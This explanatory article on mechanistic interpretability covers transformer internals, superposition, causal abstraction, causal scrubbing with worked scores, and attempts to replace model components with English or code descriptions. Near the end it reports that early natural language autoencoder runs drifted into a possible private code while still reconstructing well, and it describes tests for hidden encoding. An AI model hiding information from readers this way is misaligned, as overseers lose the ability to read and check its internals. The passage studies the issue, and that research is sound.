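# What counts as understanding a neural network's computation, and whether its parts must be replaceable by human-readable hypotheses

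## Why is a fully visible computation still not understood?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a neural network turns inputs into outputs by studying its internal workings. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, and what it computes depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, starts with random parameters. A training algorithm, rather than a person, then adjusts them trillions of times, each time to make the word that really came next in some text slightly more probable. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers can design this process without understanding the mechanisms it produces in the network, and that in almost all cases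 they do not understand them.

Researchers can read every parameter of a neural network and record every activation, meaning the number or list of numbers that a part of the network produces while processing a given input. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares this to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on each neuron. It adds that these numbers are still not an explanation and are of little use for predicting how a language model will respond to a new prompt.

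People disagree about what an explanation would have to look like. One demanding answer is that people understand a part of a network only if a human-readable account of that part can replace it without changing how the model behaves. To judge that answer, we need some idea of what the parts are.

### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. Take the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which a good model continues with "basketball". The model's software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Suppose each word here is one token, so the prompt has six positions. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, and from then on each position has its own running list. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this list the residual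 stream. It has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

The lists then go through a stack of layers (GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96), and each layer has an attention stage followed by a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Both stages compute something from the current lists and add the result back in. If *h* stands for the lists as they enter a layer, and one leaves out a rescaling step, the layer does this:

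*h′* = *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h″* = *h′* + MLP(*h′*)

Each stage only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token lists and everything earlier stages have added. Researchers say that layers "read from" the stream, by matrix multiplication, and "write to" it, by addition. What a layer adds stays in the stream for all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

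Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the ones before it, mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the mixture to the residual stream at the receiving position. Elhage and colleagues stress that a head determines which positions it copies from separately from what it copies. In the example, a head in one of the first layers can copy the identity of "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", so that the list there carries both names. A later head can carry the sport from "Jordan" to the final "of", where the model predicts the next word.

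Between those two moves, the MLPs have to turn a pair of names into a sport. An MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's list of numbers by a matrix to get a longer list (typically four times as long), applies a simple function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the neurons. A common choice for the function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

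A model that only added up the evidence from each name separately would correctly label Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan as basketball players, but it would tend to label Michael Duncan as one too. A neuron could avoid this mistake by computing ReLU(*m* + *j* − 1), where *m* is 1 if the first name is Michael, *j* is 1 if the surname is Jordan, and each is otherwise 0. The result is 1 when both names are present and 0 in all other cases.

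After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and "basketball" gets one of the highest scores.

3Blue1Brown, a site that teaches mathematics, explains MLPs using the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball. It describes their computations as relatively simple but warns that interpreting what they are doing is exceedingly challenging. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) met this difficulty in *Fact Finding*, where they studied how a language model recalls which sport an athlete plays. They traced the recall to five consecutive MLP layers that get the sport right for 86 per cent of the athletes in a filtered set. Although they could inspect every weight in those layers, they reported that they had mostly failed to work out how the layers do it.

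### Why single neurons are hard to read

A single neuron is often strongly active for several concepts that, as far as a person can tell, are unrelated. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Attention heads have the same problem. Neurons would be easier to interpret if each stood for one concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes what such a neuron would look like. It would be strongly active on the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and changing its activation would push the output towards or away from blue things. One could then label it "blue".

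This is why researchers have largely moved from studying neurons to studying features. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that researchers think represents one property of the input or the computation, and it may be spread over many neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A space with *d* dimensions has only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, but it has room for far more that are nearly perpendicular. The overlap between them causes little interference as long as few features are active at once. Under this hypothesis, a single neuron takes part in many features.

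The residual stream looks crowded enough for superposition. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the stream has to carry the output of about 100 neurons for each of its dimensions. But Barez and colleagues maintain that superposition in large language models is only a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can also arise when there are no more features than neurons.

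If features do not line up with neurons, researchers need another way to find them. They can train a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A transcoder also uses sparse features, but it takes a layer's input and approximates the layer's output. It can therefore replace a step of the computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder only re-expresses the activations.

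A circuit is a subset of the model's parts and connections that someone claims carries out a particular behaviour. For the prompt above, a candidate circuit would contain the head that brings the first name to the surname, some MLP neurons or features, and the head that carries the sport to the end. The crudest way to check this claim is ablation, which removes a part's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to an average, or to a value from another input. If the model stops answering "basketball", the part mattered somehow, but it may still have mattered even if nothing changes. Quanta Magazine describes models with many independent clusters of components that all do the same thing, and models in which other components take over the work of one that researchers have switched off.

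### The microprocessor study

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested neuroscience's version of the hope that more data and more ablations will eventually add up to an explanation. It used a machine that engineers already understand completely, the MOS 6502, a chip that (with a near-identical twin) powered the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and Atari's early games console. An earlier team had photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out the wiring of its 3,510 switching transistors, which gave a simulation exact enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording ran ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the games as three behaviours of an animal. They could read the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

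"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports a causal test in which transistors were disabled one at a time, by forcing each permanently on, to see whether a game still drew its first picture. Losing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, 200 more were necessary for two games, and 186 were necessary for exactly one. Those 186 implement simple general functions, such as adding, that only one game happened to need during the seconds of the test. The reasoning that neuroscientists often apply to damaged brains would wrongly classify some of them as Donkey Kong transistors.

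The purely observational methods also produced structure, much of which resembled real brain data. Some transistors' switching rates closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, though Jonas and Kording knew that the examples they showed had no direct role in setting it. Clustering the wiring in one region produced several "types" of transistor, although the chip physically has only one. A method for inferring which regions influence which others got some links right, but in Pitfall it missed the influence of the accumulator (the store that holds running results) on the other registers. When Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of all the transistors into six underlying signals, one matched the chip's clock and another matched its switching between reading and writing memory, but these real matches did not explain how the chip processes information.

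An engineering student learns a different kind of explanation of the same chip. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out, for example by adding the contents of two registers in its arithmetic unit, stores the result, and starts again. The adder consists of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. None of the analyses recovered this hierarchy.

It is less clear how far this lesson applies to language models. Jonas and Kording call their own use of the methods naïve, and they simulated only the games starting up. They also say it would have helped to control exactly which code the chip was running, so that each experiment isolated a single operation. Interpretability researchers have something close to this control, because they can write any prompt and compare two that differ by a word. Jonas and Kording add that it would have helped to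 know what to look for. If they had known that processors contain adders, they could have searched for one. For a trained network, there is usually no such list of parts and no textbook to check the answer against. Anyone who proposes an explanation of a part therefore needs a way to test it without already knowing the right answer.

### The replacement standard

Jonas and Kording mention in passing a possible test for understanding a brain region, which is whether we can describe its inputs, transformation and outputs so accurately that a wholly synthetic component could replace it. In December 2025, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, proposed a version of this test for neural networks. His *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* is a personal defence of the goal of understanding networks fully, which critics think is unattainable. It suggests measuring progress by two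 kinds of substitution.

One test of understanding applies to features. A researcher finds an explanation of when a feature is active, for instance "names of basketball players". A person or program given only this explanation and the text then estimates how active the feature should be at each token. The researcher runs the model with these estimates in place of the real activations. The explanation succeeds if the model performs no worse, usually measured by loss, which is how badly the model predicts the next token. If the loss goes up, the rest of the network was using something the explanation left out.

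For circuits, Gao asks researchers to show that the proposed parts are necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. He suggests using causal scrubbing or some successor to it. Causal scrubbing swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that the swap should make no difference. Here too, the model's performance must not degrade.

Replacing part of a network shows understanding only if the replacement comes from something a person can read. The simulated 6502 microprocessor reproduces the real chip's behaviour because it copies the wiring, but Jonas and Kording, who studied it, still had all of its computation left to explain.

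Gao offers these tests only as ways to tell whether the field is improving. He says that none of them is watertight and admits that there is no watertight definition of full understanding either. He also reports that the strongest metrics he and others can devise give every existing technique a score of exactly zero, so researchers have to use weaker ones. The strict standard, under which nobody understands a part until its replacement passes the tests, goes further than Gao does and needs its own argument.

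### Four things "understanding" may mean

Whether that step is justified depends partly on what one means by "understanding." In this literature the word covers at least four achievements, and a researcher can have one without the others.

Describing a part means saying in human terms what it does, such as that a feature marks basketball players or that a block adds two bytes. Descriptions can be at different levels, and Jonas and Kording borrow a scheme for these from the neuroscientists David Marr and Tomaso Poggio, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. A description can be correct about the problem without explaining the procedure.

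Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour on untried inputs, even arbitrary ones, or to reach other practical goals. Correct predictions alone don't show this kind of understanding, because someone who has watched a model name the sports of a thousand athletes can guess what it will say about the next one without having looked inside.

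Those practical goals include intervening, which means changing the network to get a desired result. In 2002, the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio, and held that we understand a system once we can repair it. But an intervention can succeed with rather little knowledge. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers can sometimes change a model's information about a concept by editing one part of the model, even when they have strong evidence that the concept is stored in another.

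The replacement standard requires rebuilding the computation from an account definite enough to run. A label like "basketball players" does not qualify until someone specifies how active the feature should be on each token. Someone must also decide what the replacement has to preserve. For example, replacing the five MLP layers in the athlete study with a short rule that always gave the right sport would not degrade performance, but the rule would not reproduce the original layers' errors on about one athlete in seven.

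## How is a hypothesis about a model's parts tested by substitution?

Researchers can test a hypothesis about what a part of a network does before building a replacement for that part. They run the model on one input while giving the part the activation it had on another, a method called an interchange intervention or activation patching. If the two inputs are alike in the only respect that the part is supposed to register, the swap should not change the output. If they differ in that respect, the output should change in the way the hypothesis predicts.

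### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

A blog post from Stanford AI Lab explains the procedure with a network that adds three numbers without ever making a mistake. Its correct answers don't reveal how it adds them. One hypothesis is that it first adds *a* and *b*, keeps *c* separate, and then combines the two:

*S* = *a* + *b*, output = *S* + *c*

Suppose a researcher suspects that a hidden part of the network, L3, carries *S*, the sum of the first two numbers. She takes the inputs (1, 3, 5) and (4, 5, 6), for which *S* is 4 and 9. On paper, she runs the algorithm on the first input but sets *S* to 9, which gives 9 + 5 = 14. She then runs the network on the first input, but replaces L3's activation with the one from the second input. If the network also outputs 14, rather than one of the ordinary answers, 9 and 15, this is evidence that L3 carries *S*. If L3 carried *b* +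 *c* instead, the output would be 1 + 11 = 12. But it would also be 12 if L3 carried only *a*, so one pair of inputs can't distinguish all the possibilities.

If the network and the algorithm agree in this way on all inputs, *S* is a causal abstraction of L3. If every variable in the algorithm has such a counterpart, the whole algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, give the general definition. They treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models, meaning sets of variables with a mechanism for each variable that computes its value from the others. An intervention overrides a mechanism and fixes the value. To compare the two models, a researcher assigns each variable of the algorithm its own group of network variables, and adds a function that translates the group's activations into a value of that variable.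 The algorithm is an exact abstraction if it makes no difference whether one translates before or after running the model:

τ(network run under *i*) = algorithm run under ω(*i*)

Here *i* is an intervention on the network, ω turns it into the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's resulting state. Geiger and colleagues show that such an abstraction simplifies the network by dropping some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. In the adder, for example, many slightly different activations of L3 could all count as "9".

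Groups of whole neurons are too coarse for features that are spread over overlapping sets of neurons, so Geiger and colleagues also allow a reversible change of coordinates. A researcher can rotate the activations so that a feature's direction becomes a single coordinate, swap that coordinate's value, and rotate back.

A network may match an algorithm only roughly. The usual measure of how well they match is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of tested swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. Stanford AI Lab points out that a network can have perfect ordinary accuracy and still score below 100 per cent on this measure. A low score may mean that the algorithm is wrong or that the researcher matched its variables to the wrong parts of the network. The number of possible alignments between variables and parts is enormous, so researchers first narrow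 them down with other methods, such as small models trained to predict a variable from the activations. They can also avoid the search by training a network to have the structure they want.

### Causal scrubbing step by step

An explanation of a whole behaviour usually makes many such claims, and also implies that everything else in the model is irrelevant. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a way to test all of this at once. A hypothesis consists of two graphs and a mapping. One graph shows the model's real computation, with a node for each step and arrows for what feeds into what. The other, which is much smaller, shows the proposed explanation, and its nodes are things a person can understand. The mapping gives each node of the explanation its own node in the model, and wherever the explanation has an arrow, the model must have one between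 the corresponding nodes. Any part of the model outside the mapping counts as irrelevant to the behaviour.

Causal scrubbing tests the claim that if two inputs give a node of the explanation the same value, the corresponding part's activations on those inputs should be interchangeable. This claim is weaker than the one causal abstraction tests, because the mapping does not specify how to translate activations into values, which causal abstraction requires.

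Here is an invented example. A small model labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative. A researcher thinks it labels a review positive if the review contains "good" and does not contain "not". In her hypothesis, part P registers whether "good" occurs, part Q registers whether "not" occurs, and the rest of the model, R, is irrelevant. A scrubbing program would then do the following:

1. It picks a reference review at random, say "The soup was good", starts at the model's output, and works backwards to the parts that feed into it.
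2. For P, it picks another review that contains "good" and takes P's activation from there. "The service was not good" will do, because P supposedly registers only the word "good". "The soup was cold" will not.
3. For Q, it separately picks a review without "not". This time "The soup was cold" will do.
4. For R, it picks any review at all.
5. It computes the output from this mixture and measures the loss against the reference review's label.

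In a deeper model, P would have inputs of its own. The program would then treat the review it picked for P as the new reference and repeat the procedure level by level until it reached the text. Each path from input to output can therefore carry a different review. However, all the irrelevant parts that feed into the same node share one random input, because otherwise the result would depend on how finely the researcher had divided up the model. The program repeats the whole procedure for many reference reviews and averages the loss.

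The program makes as many swaps as the hypothesis permits. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* proves that this makes the mixture of inputs as random as possible, provided that each node of the explanation still receives the combinations of values it normally would.

Redwood replaces activations with ones from other inputs because it thinks that setting them to zero or to their average tests the wrong claim. A part can be irrelevant because it carries no information about the right answer, even if the model would break without it. Other components may also take over from a part that is switched off. According to the appendix, an activation from another input can avoid this because it leaves the part switched on but with the wrong information, so the model does worse.

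### Loss recovered

To turn the result into a score, Redwood compares the scrubbed model with the original and with a baseline:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − original loss)

Suppose the review model has a loss of 0.10, which rises to 0.15 after scrubbing. The baseline is 0.69, the loss from always giving each label a probability of 50 per cent. The score is (0.69 − 0.15) / (0.69 − 0.10) = 0.54 / 0.59, or about 92 per cent.

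Many mistakes could explain the missing 8 per cent. P may also respond to "great", in which case its activation from "The soup was great" would wrongly push a negative review towards a positive label. R may contain a part that responds to exclamation marks. P may be weaker when "not" comes just before "good", and the swaps would break this connection between P and Q. The researcher could change her description of P to "contains 'good' or 'great'" and see whether the score goes up.

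The score can be negative or exceed 100 per cent, and according to the appendix it is not very meaningful as a fraction. A score of 92 per cent therefore does not show that she had explained 92 per cent of the computation.

The score also depends heavily on the baseline. Redwood normally uses the loss from shuffling the correct labels among the model's outputs. This is higher than the loss from a cautious, uninformed guess, because confident wrong answers have a high loss. If the review model gave the right label a probability of just over 90 per cent on every review, and half the reviews were positive, shuffling would give a baseline of about 1.23. The same scrubbed model would then score about 96 per cent.

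Geiger and colleagues include causal scrubbing among the methods that their theory of causal abstraction unifies. In a comment on the Redwood Research post, Erik Jenner called the differences between scrubbing and causal abstraction "differences in implementation of fundamentally the same idea". One difference is that researchers can use an interchange intervention to deliberately change a variable and check whether the output changes as predicted, while causal scrubbing tests only whether the model's average performance stays the same when it should.

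### Balanced brackets

Redwood first applied the method to a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. A sequence is balanced, as (()()) is, if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones and if, reading from the left, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones. The model did this almost perfectly, with a loss of 0.0003. Redwood's researchers had already studied the model by other means and thought three attention heads supplied the information for the final decision.

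In the first version of the hypothesis, two heads check that the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal, and the third checks that the nesting depth never goes below zero. This version recovered 88 per cent of the loss. The researchers then added that the first two heads also check whether the sequence starts with an opening bracket, and the score rose to 93 per cent. They could not have identified the missing check from the 88 per cent score alone.

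The next versions also specified where the heads get their information. Redwood proposed that the first two heads use only information from the first bracket's position, where an earlier head has stored the proportion of opening brackets in the sequence. With this claim included, the score fell back to 88 per cent. Replacing it with a claim about how the third head checks each position gave 84 per cent, and including both claims gave 72 per cent.

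A more detailed hypothesis can score lower than a vaguer one without being worse, because it permits more swaps and so gives more chances to expose a mistake. The most detailed version here combined up to 51 different inputs in a single run. A hypothesis that treats the whole model as one part that produces the right answer would score about 100 per cent but explain nothing about how the model does so. Redwood concluded from the 72 per cent score that its explanation was subtly wrong, either because it left out some paths or because it had not identified the features quite correctly.

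Although the scrubbed model scored 72 per cent, its loss was higher than it would have been from guessing without looking at the brackets. With shuffled labels, the loss was 4.30, so a score of 72 per cent corresponds to a loss of about 1.2. About 26 per cent of the sequences were balanced, and giving every sequence a 26 per cent chance of being balanced would produce a loss of only about 0.57. Redwood's researchers acknowledged this but still considered the result meaningful, because the scrubbed model keeps the original's extreme confidence and each mistake therefore adds a lot to its loss.

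### Repeated text

The second application concerns induction, a simple way for language models to continue repeated text. If "Dursley" appears early in a passage and the model later reaches "Durs", it can look up what followed "Durs" before and predict "ley". *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests the standard account of how this works in a model with two attention layers and no MLPs.

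An attention head computes its attention weights by comparing a query from the current position with a key at each available position. The information it then copies is called the value. In the standard account, a head in the first layer copies the identity of each token to the position after it, so the key at the position of "ley" means "comes after Durs". A head in the second layer, whose query means "Durs", matches this key and copies "ley". Redwood translated this account into three claims: the query depends only on the token at its own position, the value depends only on the token at its own position, and the key depends only on the first-layer head that copies the previous token.

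The researchers used a different baseline this time, the loss when the induction heads received activations from another text chosen at random. That loss was 0.213, compared with 0.160 for the original model. The table gives the percentage of this difference recovered when they scrubbed the query, key and value separately and together.

| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
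| Standard account | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| Also allows the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| Also lets the query and key use the last three tokens | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| Leaves four first-layer heads unscrubbed for the query and key | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
| Replaces that exemption with a simple rule for three heads in the query | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |

The standard account scored much worse when tested as a whole than any of its parts did when tested separately, which is a good argument for making all the permitted swaps at once. The refinements also show why researchers should not simply choose the hypothesis with the highest score. Redwood got 91 per cent by exempting four heads from the test, but was unhappy with how little this explained. Three of those heads usually attend to earlier copies of the current token. Since the copies are identical, the researchers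 guessed that these heads behave as if they always attended to the current token. Replacing the exemption with this rule lowered the score to 86 per cent, but the hypothesis again included a specific claim about what these heads do.

Some of the researchers who had proposed the standard account roughly predicted its 35 per cent score when Redwood described the experiment to them. The account may still be a useful first description of induction heads, but it leaves out much of what these heads use, even in a tiny model.

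Redwood's Buck Shlegeris later wrote that his biggest regret was thinking he knew how to interpret such numbers. He suggested checking whether an explanation helps with something else, such as finding inputs that fool the model. In a later review, he still called the metric the most reasonable one available, but said the project's core contribution was negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability research. He also thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy. A reply to his review reported more success with toy models, including an explanation of modular addition that held up well under scrubbing.

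### How the score can mislead

A good score is weaker evidence for a hypothesis than a bad score is against it, because random swaps can improve the model's performance on some inputs and so offset damage on others. Redwood's appendix gives an extreme example in which a model must either guess the last bit of a scrambled number or answer "I don't know", which scores 0. On easy questions, a correct guess scores 2 and a wrong one −1. On hard questions, the scores are 10 and −20. The model cannot unscramble the number, so it guesses on easy questions and answers "I don't know" on hard ones. If both kinds are equally common, it averages 0.25 points.

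One false hypothesis is that the model outputs its guess on easy questions and the right answer on hard ones. When the program scrubs a hard question whose answer is 1, it can pick any input for which the hypothesis gives 1. About half of these are easy questions on which the model guesses 1. Choosing swaps this way supplies the scrubbed model with right answers, so it answers half the hard questions correctly and none incorrectly. Its average rises to about 2.6 points, even though the swaps make it worse on easy questions.

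Redwood describes a similar problem that can occur in real models. Some models have parts that suppress a rule of thumb in case it doesn't apply. If researchers test only inputs where the rule does apply, these parts only hurt performance. Scrubbing them makes the rule look more effective than it is, which can hide that the hypothesis omits something useful.

Comparing the two models' outputs on each input, rather than their average losses, might catch such cases. A reader of the appendix proposed this with the example of a network that computes sin(*x*) on data where the correct answer is always 0. An explanation that computes cos(*x*) can have the same average error but quite different outputs. The reply was that the method can indeed miss this, but that matching every output would force researchers to explain random noise as well. The reply also included an example where matching outputs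 is not enough. If a network computes sin(*x*) + sin(*x*) − sin(*x*), an explanation with a single sin(*x*) gives exactly the right outputs but overlooks two of the three components.

I think the objection about noise is a reason to report both measures, not a reason to rely on the average alone.

The score also depends on which inputs the researchers choose. In the induction experiment, Redwood used only texts ending in tokens for which induction is often helpful, so the scores apply only to such texts. If two features always occur together in the data, the program makes the same swaps for both, so the test cannot show which one a part responds to. The program also needs inputs with exactly matching values, which may not exist. In Redwood's example, a hypothesis involves a first name and a surname at several specific positions, and a large collection of web text may contain only one match.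 Continuous quantities pose a similar problem because the program does not swap values that are merely close. Redwood tried a version that allows approximate swaps but had not resolved its conceptual problems.

Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish hypotheses that differ only in how they get from the same inputs to the same outputs, unless they name the steps in between. Take the network that adds three numbers. If a hypothesis treats the whole adder as one node that outputs the sum, it gets the same score whether the network starts with *a* + *b* or with *b* + *c*. Swaps can separate the two only once the hypothesis assigns the intermediate sum to a part of the network. (Even then, more than one algorithm may fit the same network.)

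Redwood's rules make this harder to avoid, because they let researchers rewrite the model's computation in any form that gives the same outputs. This is often useful, for instance to split an activation into a feature and a remainder, but it also permits replacing the computation with a giant lookup table. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, the project's full write-up by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, calls this freedom one of the approach's biggest theoretical problems. In the appendix, they respond that the method is meant to check whether a given interpretation is faithful, and was never meant to guarantee that it describes a mechanism.

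### Letting an adversary choose the swaps

As a remedy, Redwood proposes letting an adversary attack the hypothesis, an idea it credits largely to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group. If the hypothesis is right, the score should stay about the same under any selection of the swaps it permits, not only when the program makes all of them at random. The adversary, a person or a program, therefore looks for the selection that changes the score most.

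The adversary adds a detail to the hypothesis, and the program then makes only the swaps that both the original hypothesis and the addition permit. In the guessing game, the adversary could add that it matters whether a question is easy or hard. The program could then no longer substitute easy questions for hard ones. The scrubbed model would again output "I don't know" on every hard question, and its average score would fall from about 2.6 points to 0.25. This large change shows that the hypothesis is incomplete. An adversary could similarly point out the parts that suppress a rule of thumb, so that scrubbing no longer removes their harmful effect.

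The appendix reports that this would solve all of its counterexamples, but the procedure is unfinished. The adversary may want to rewrite the model's computation in a way that is incompatible with the original hypothesis, and neither Redwood nor ARC knew how to combine the two in that case. Redwood also had no settled way to reward more specific explanations. Its researchers suspect that no efficient test can reject every false explanation, so they treat a successful hypothesis as an argument that later arguments may overturn.

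Even a hypothesis that survives every attack may be of little use to a person. According to the appendix, the explanations this process produces will probably be impossible for humans to understand by default. Redwood did not consider this a fatal problem, because many of the uses it had in mind involve AI systems or ordinary programs working with the explanations. But such an explanation would fail the standard that requires a human-readable replacement, no matter how well it scored.

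## Can a written description or hand-written code take the place of a component?

The most literal way to meet that standard is to write down what a component does, in English or in code, and run the model with the written version in the component's place. Code can run directly, but someone has to turn an English description into activations first.

### Scoring descriptions by simulation

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, used GPT-4 to write and test explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 307,200 neurons. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works* divides the method into three steps. First, GPT-4 reads passages of text along with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short explanation of what makes the neuron active. Second, given only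 that explanation and some text, GPT-4 simulates the neuron by predicting its activation on each token. Third, a program scores the explanation by how closely the predicted activations rise and fall with the real ones.

OpenAI released explanations and scores for every neuron, but said in its announcement (republished by AI Singapore, 2024) that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanations based on the neuron's responses. More capable explainer models also scored higher, although even GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. Bills and colleagues credit team member Leo Gao, who later proposed the substitution tests described above, with first noticing that the explanations were too broad.

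A description can score well in simulation because it fits the neuron's activity, even if the rest of the model doesn't use the neuron that way. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations for both fit and use. They first treated an explanation as the claim that a neuron is active on all texts that refer to a concept and on no others. They then treated it as the claim that the concept affects the model's behaviour through that neuron, so that intervening on the neuron should change what the model does with the concept. Even the explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates, and intervening on the neurons had little or none of the predicted effect. The researchers end by questioning whether English is a good medium for explanations and whether neurons are the right things to explain.

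### Why a high correlation can still wreck the model

Features from a trained dictionary are usually easier to describe than neurons, but a high correlation between a feature's simulated and real activations doesn't show that the simulation could replace the feature. Doubling all the predictions or adding a constant to them wouldn't change the correlation, but the next layer of the model would receive quite different numbers. The correlation also depends heavily on which texts are used in the test.

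Suppose a dictionary has 32,768 features, and 32 of them are active on any one token, so a typical feature is active on about one token in 1,000. Suppose a simulator predicts only whether a feature is active. It never misses an active feature, but it wrongly predicts activation on 1 per cent of the tokens where the feature is inactive. If the test texts are chosen so that the feature is active on half the tokens, the correlation between prediction and truth is 0.99. On ordinary text, about 91 per cent of the predicted activations are false, and the correlation drops to about 0.3. If all the features are simulated at once, each token gets about 330 false activations on top of its 32 real ones, and each false activation adds something to the residual stream that was not in the model's original computation.

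Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, ran this substitution with a dictionary of that size. They trained a transcoder to imitate the MLP in the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, a language model with 160 million parameters. One language model wrote a one-sentence explanation of each feature from texts on which the feature was active. Another, Llama 3 8B, read the explanation and a passage and rated from zero to ten how active the feature should be on the passage's last token. Paulo and Belrose then put the resulting activations into the transcoder, which fed its output to the rest of Pythia.

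Predictions based on the explanations correctly identified inactive features only about 80 per cent of the time. At that rate, about 6,500 features would be wrongly marked active on every token. Inserting the raw predictions made Pythia perform about as badly as a model that had barely begun training. Paulo and Belrose therefore adjusted each feature's predictions so that their overall distribution matched that of the real activations. This set most false positives to zero, but it also removed many correct predictions.

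The transcoder alone, without any English explanations, raised Pythia's loss to its level about 25 per cent of the way through training. Simulating every feature from its explanation raised the loss to its level 10 to 15 per cent of the way through, about the same as deleting the transcoder's output altogether. When the researchers simulated only some of the features, the result was worse than deleting those features if they chose them at random, and only slightly better if they chose the ones with the best-scoring explanations. A similar experiment with a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream gave similar results.

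The rewritten model did beat deletion when Paulo and Belrose fitted the adjustment to the actual distribution instead of estimating it from a sample. They expect a larger sample to have a similar effect, but they could not test this because 10,000 prompts already required 327 million separate predictions.

If the baseline is the model with the layer's output deleted, the main result corresponds to a loss recovered of roughly zero. This illustrates the score of zero that Gao reports for the strongest metrics, although he doesn't say which experiments he means. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he points out that one obstacle to adopting stricter metrics is that nobody wants to publish a result that meets a harder test but looks no more impressive than earlier ones.

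Even a successful simulation would leave some doubt about how much the explanation contributed. Llama 3 8B has 50 times as many parameters as Pythia 160M and receives the passage along with the explanation, so it can fill gaps in a vague explanation with what it learned about language in training.

### Turning activations into text and back

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, published in May 2026, describe a whole activation in several short paragraphs instead of labeling features one at a time. A second network has to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs without access to the original text.

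Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one under study. It reads the description and outputs a list of numbers. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring this list closer to the original activation, and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that make a close reconstruction possible. The measure of success is the share of variance explained:

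variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The autoencoders in the study scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on three of Anthropic's Claude models. One of these, Claude Opus 4.6, was much larger than any model in the earlier simulation experiments.

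The training objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The two networks could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text did degenerate into gibberish while the reconstructions kept improving. To avoid this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on descriptions written by Claude Opus 4.5. They showed Claude snippets of ordinary text and asked it to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the point where each snippet stops. The verbaliser learned to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. After this initial training alone, the reconstructions explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variance. The style of the explanations, and possibly some of their content, therefore comes from another model's guesses about what goes on inside a language model.

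To look for a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. If the information had been in the choice or order of the words, these changes should have destroyed it. They reduced the variance explained only slightly, and the reduction did not grow during training. Condensing a description to two or three sentences reduced it much more, but condensing also removes content. The results are good evidence that most of the information the reconstructor uses is in the meaning of the text.

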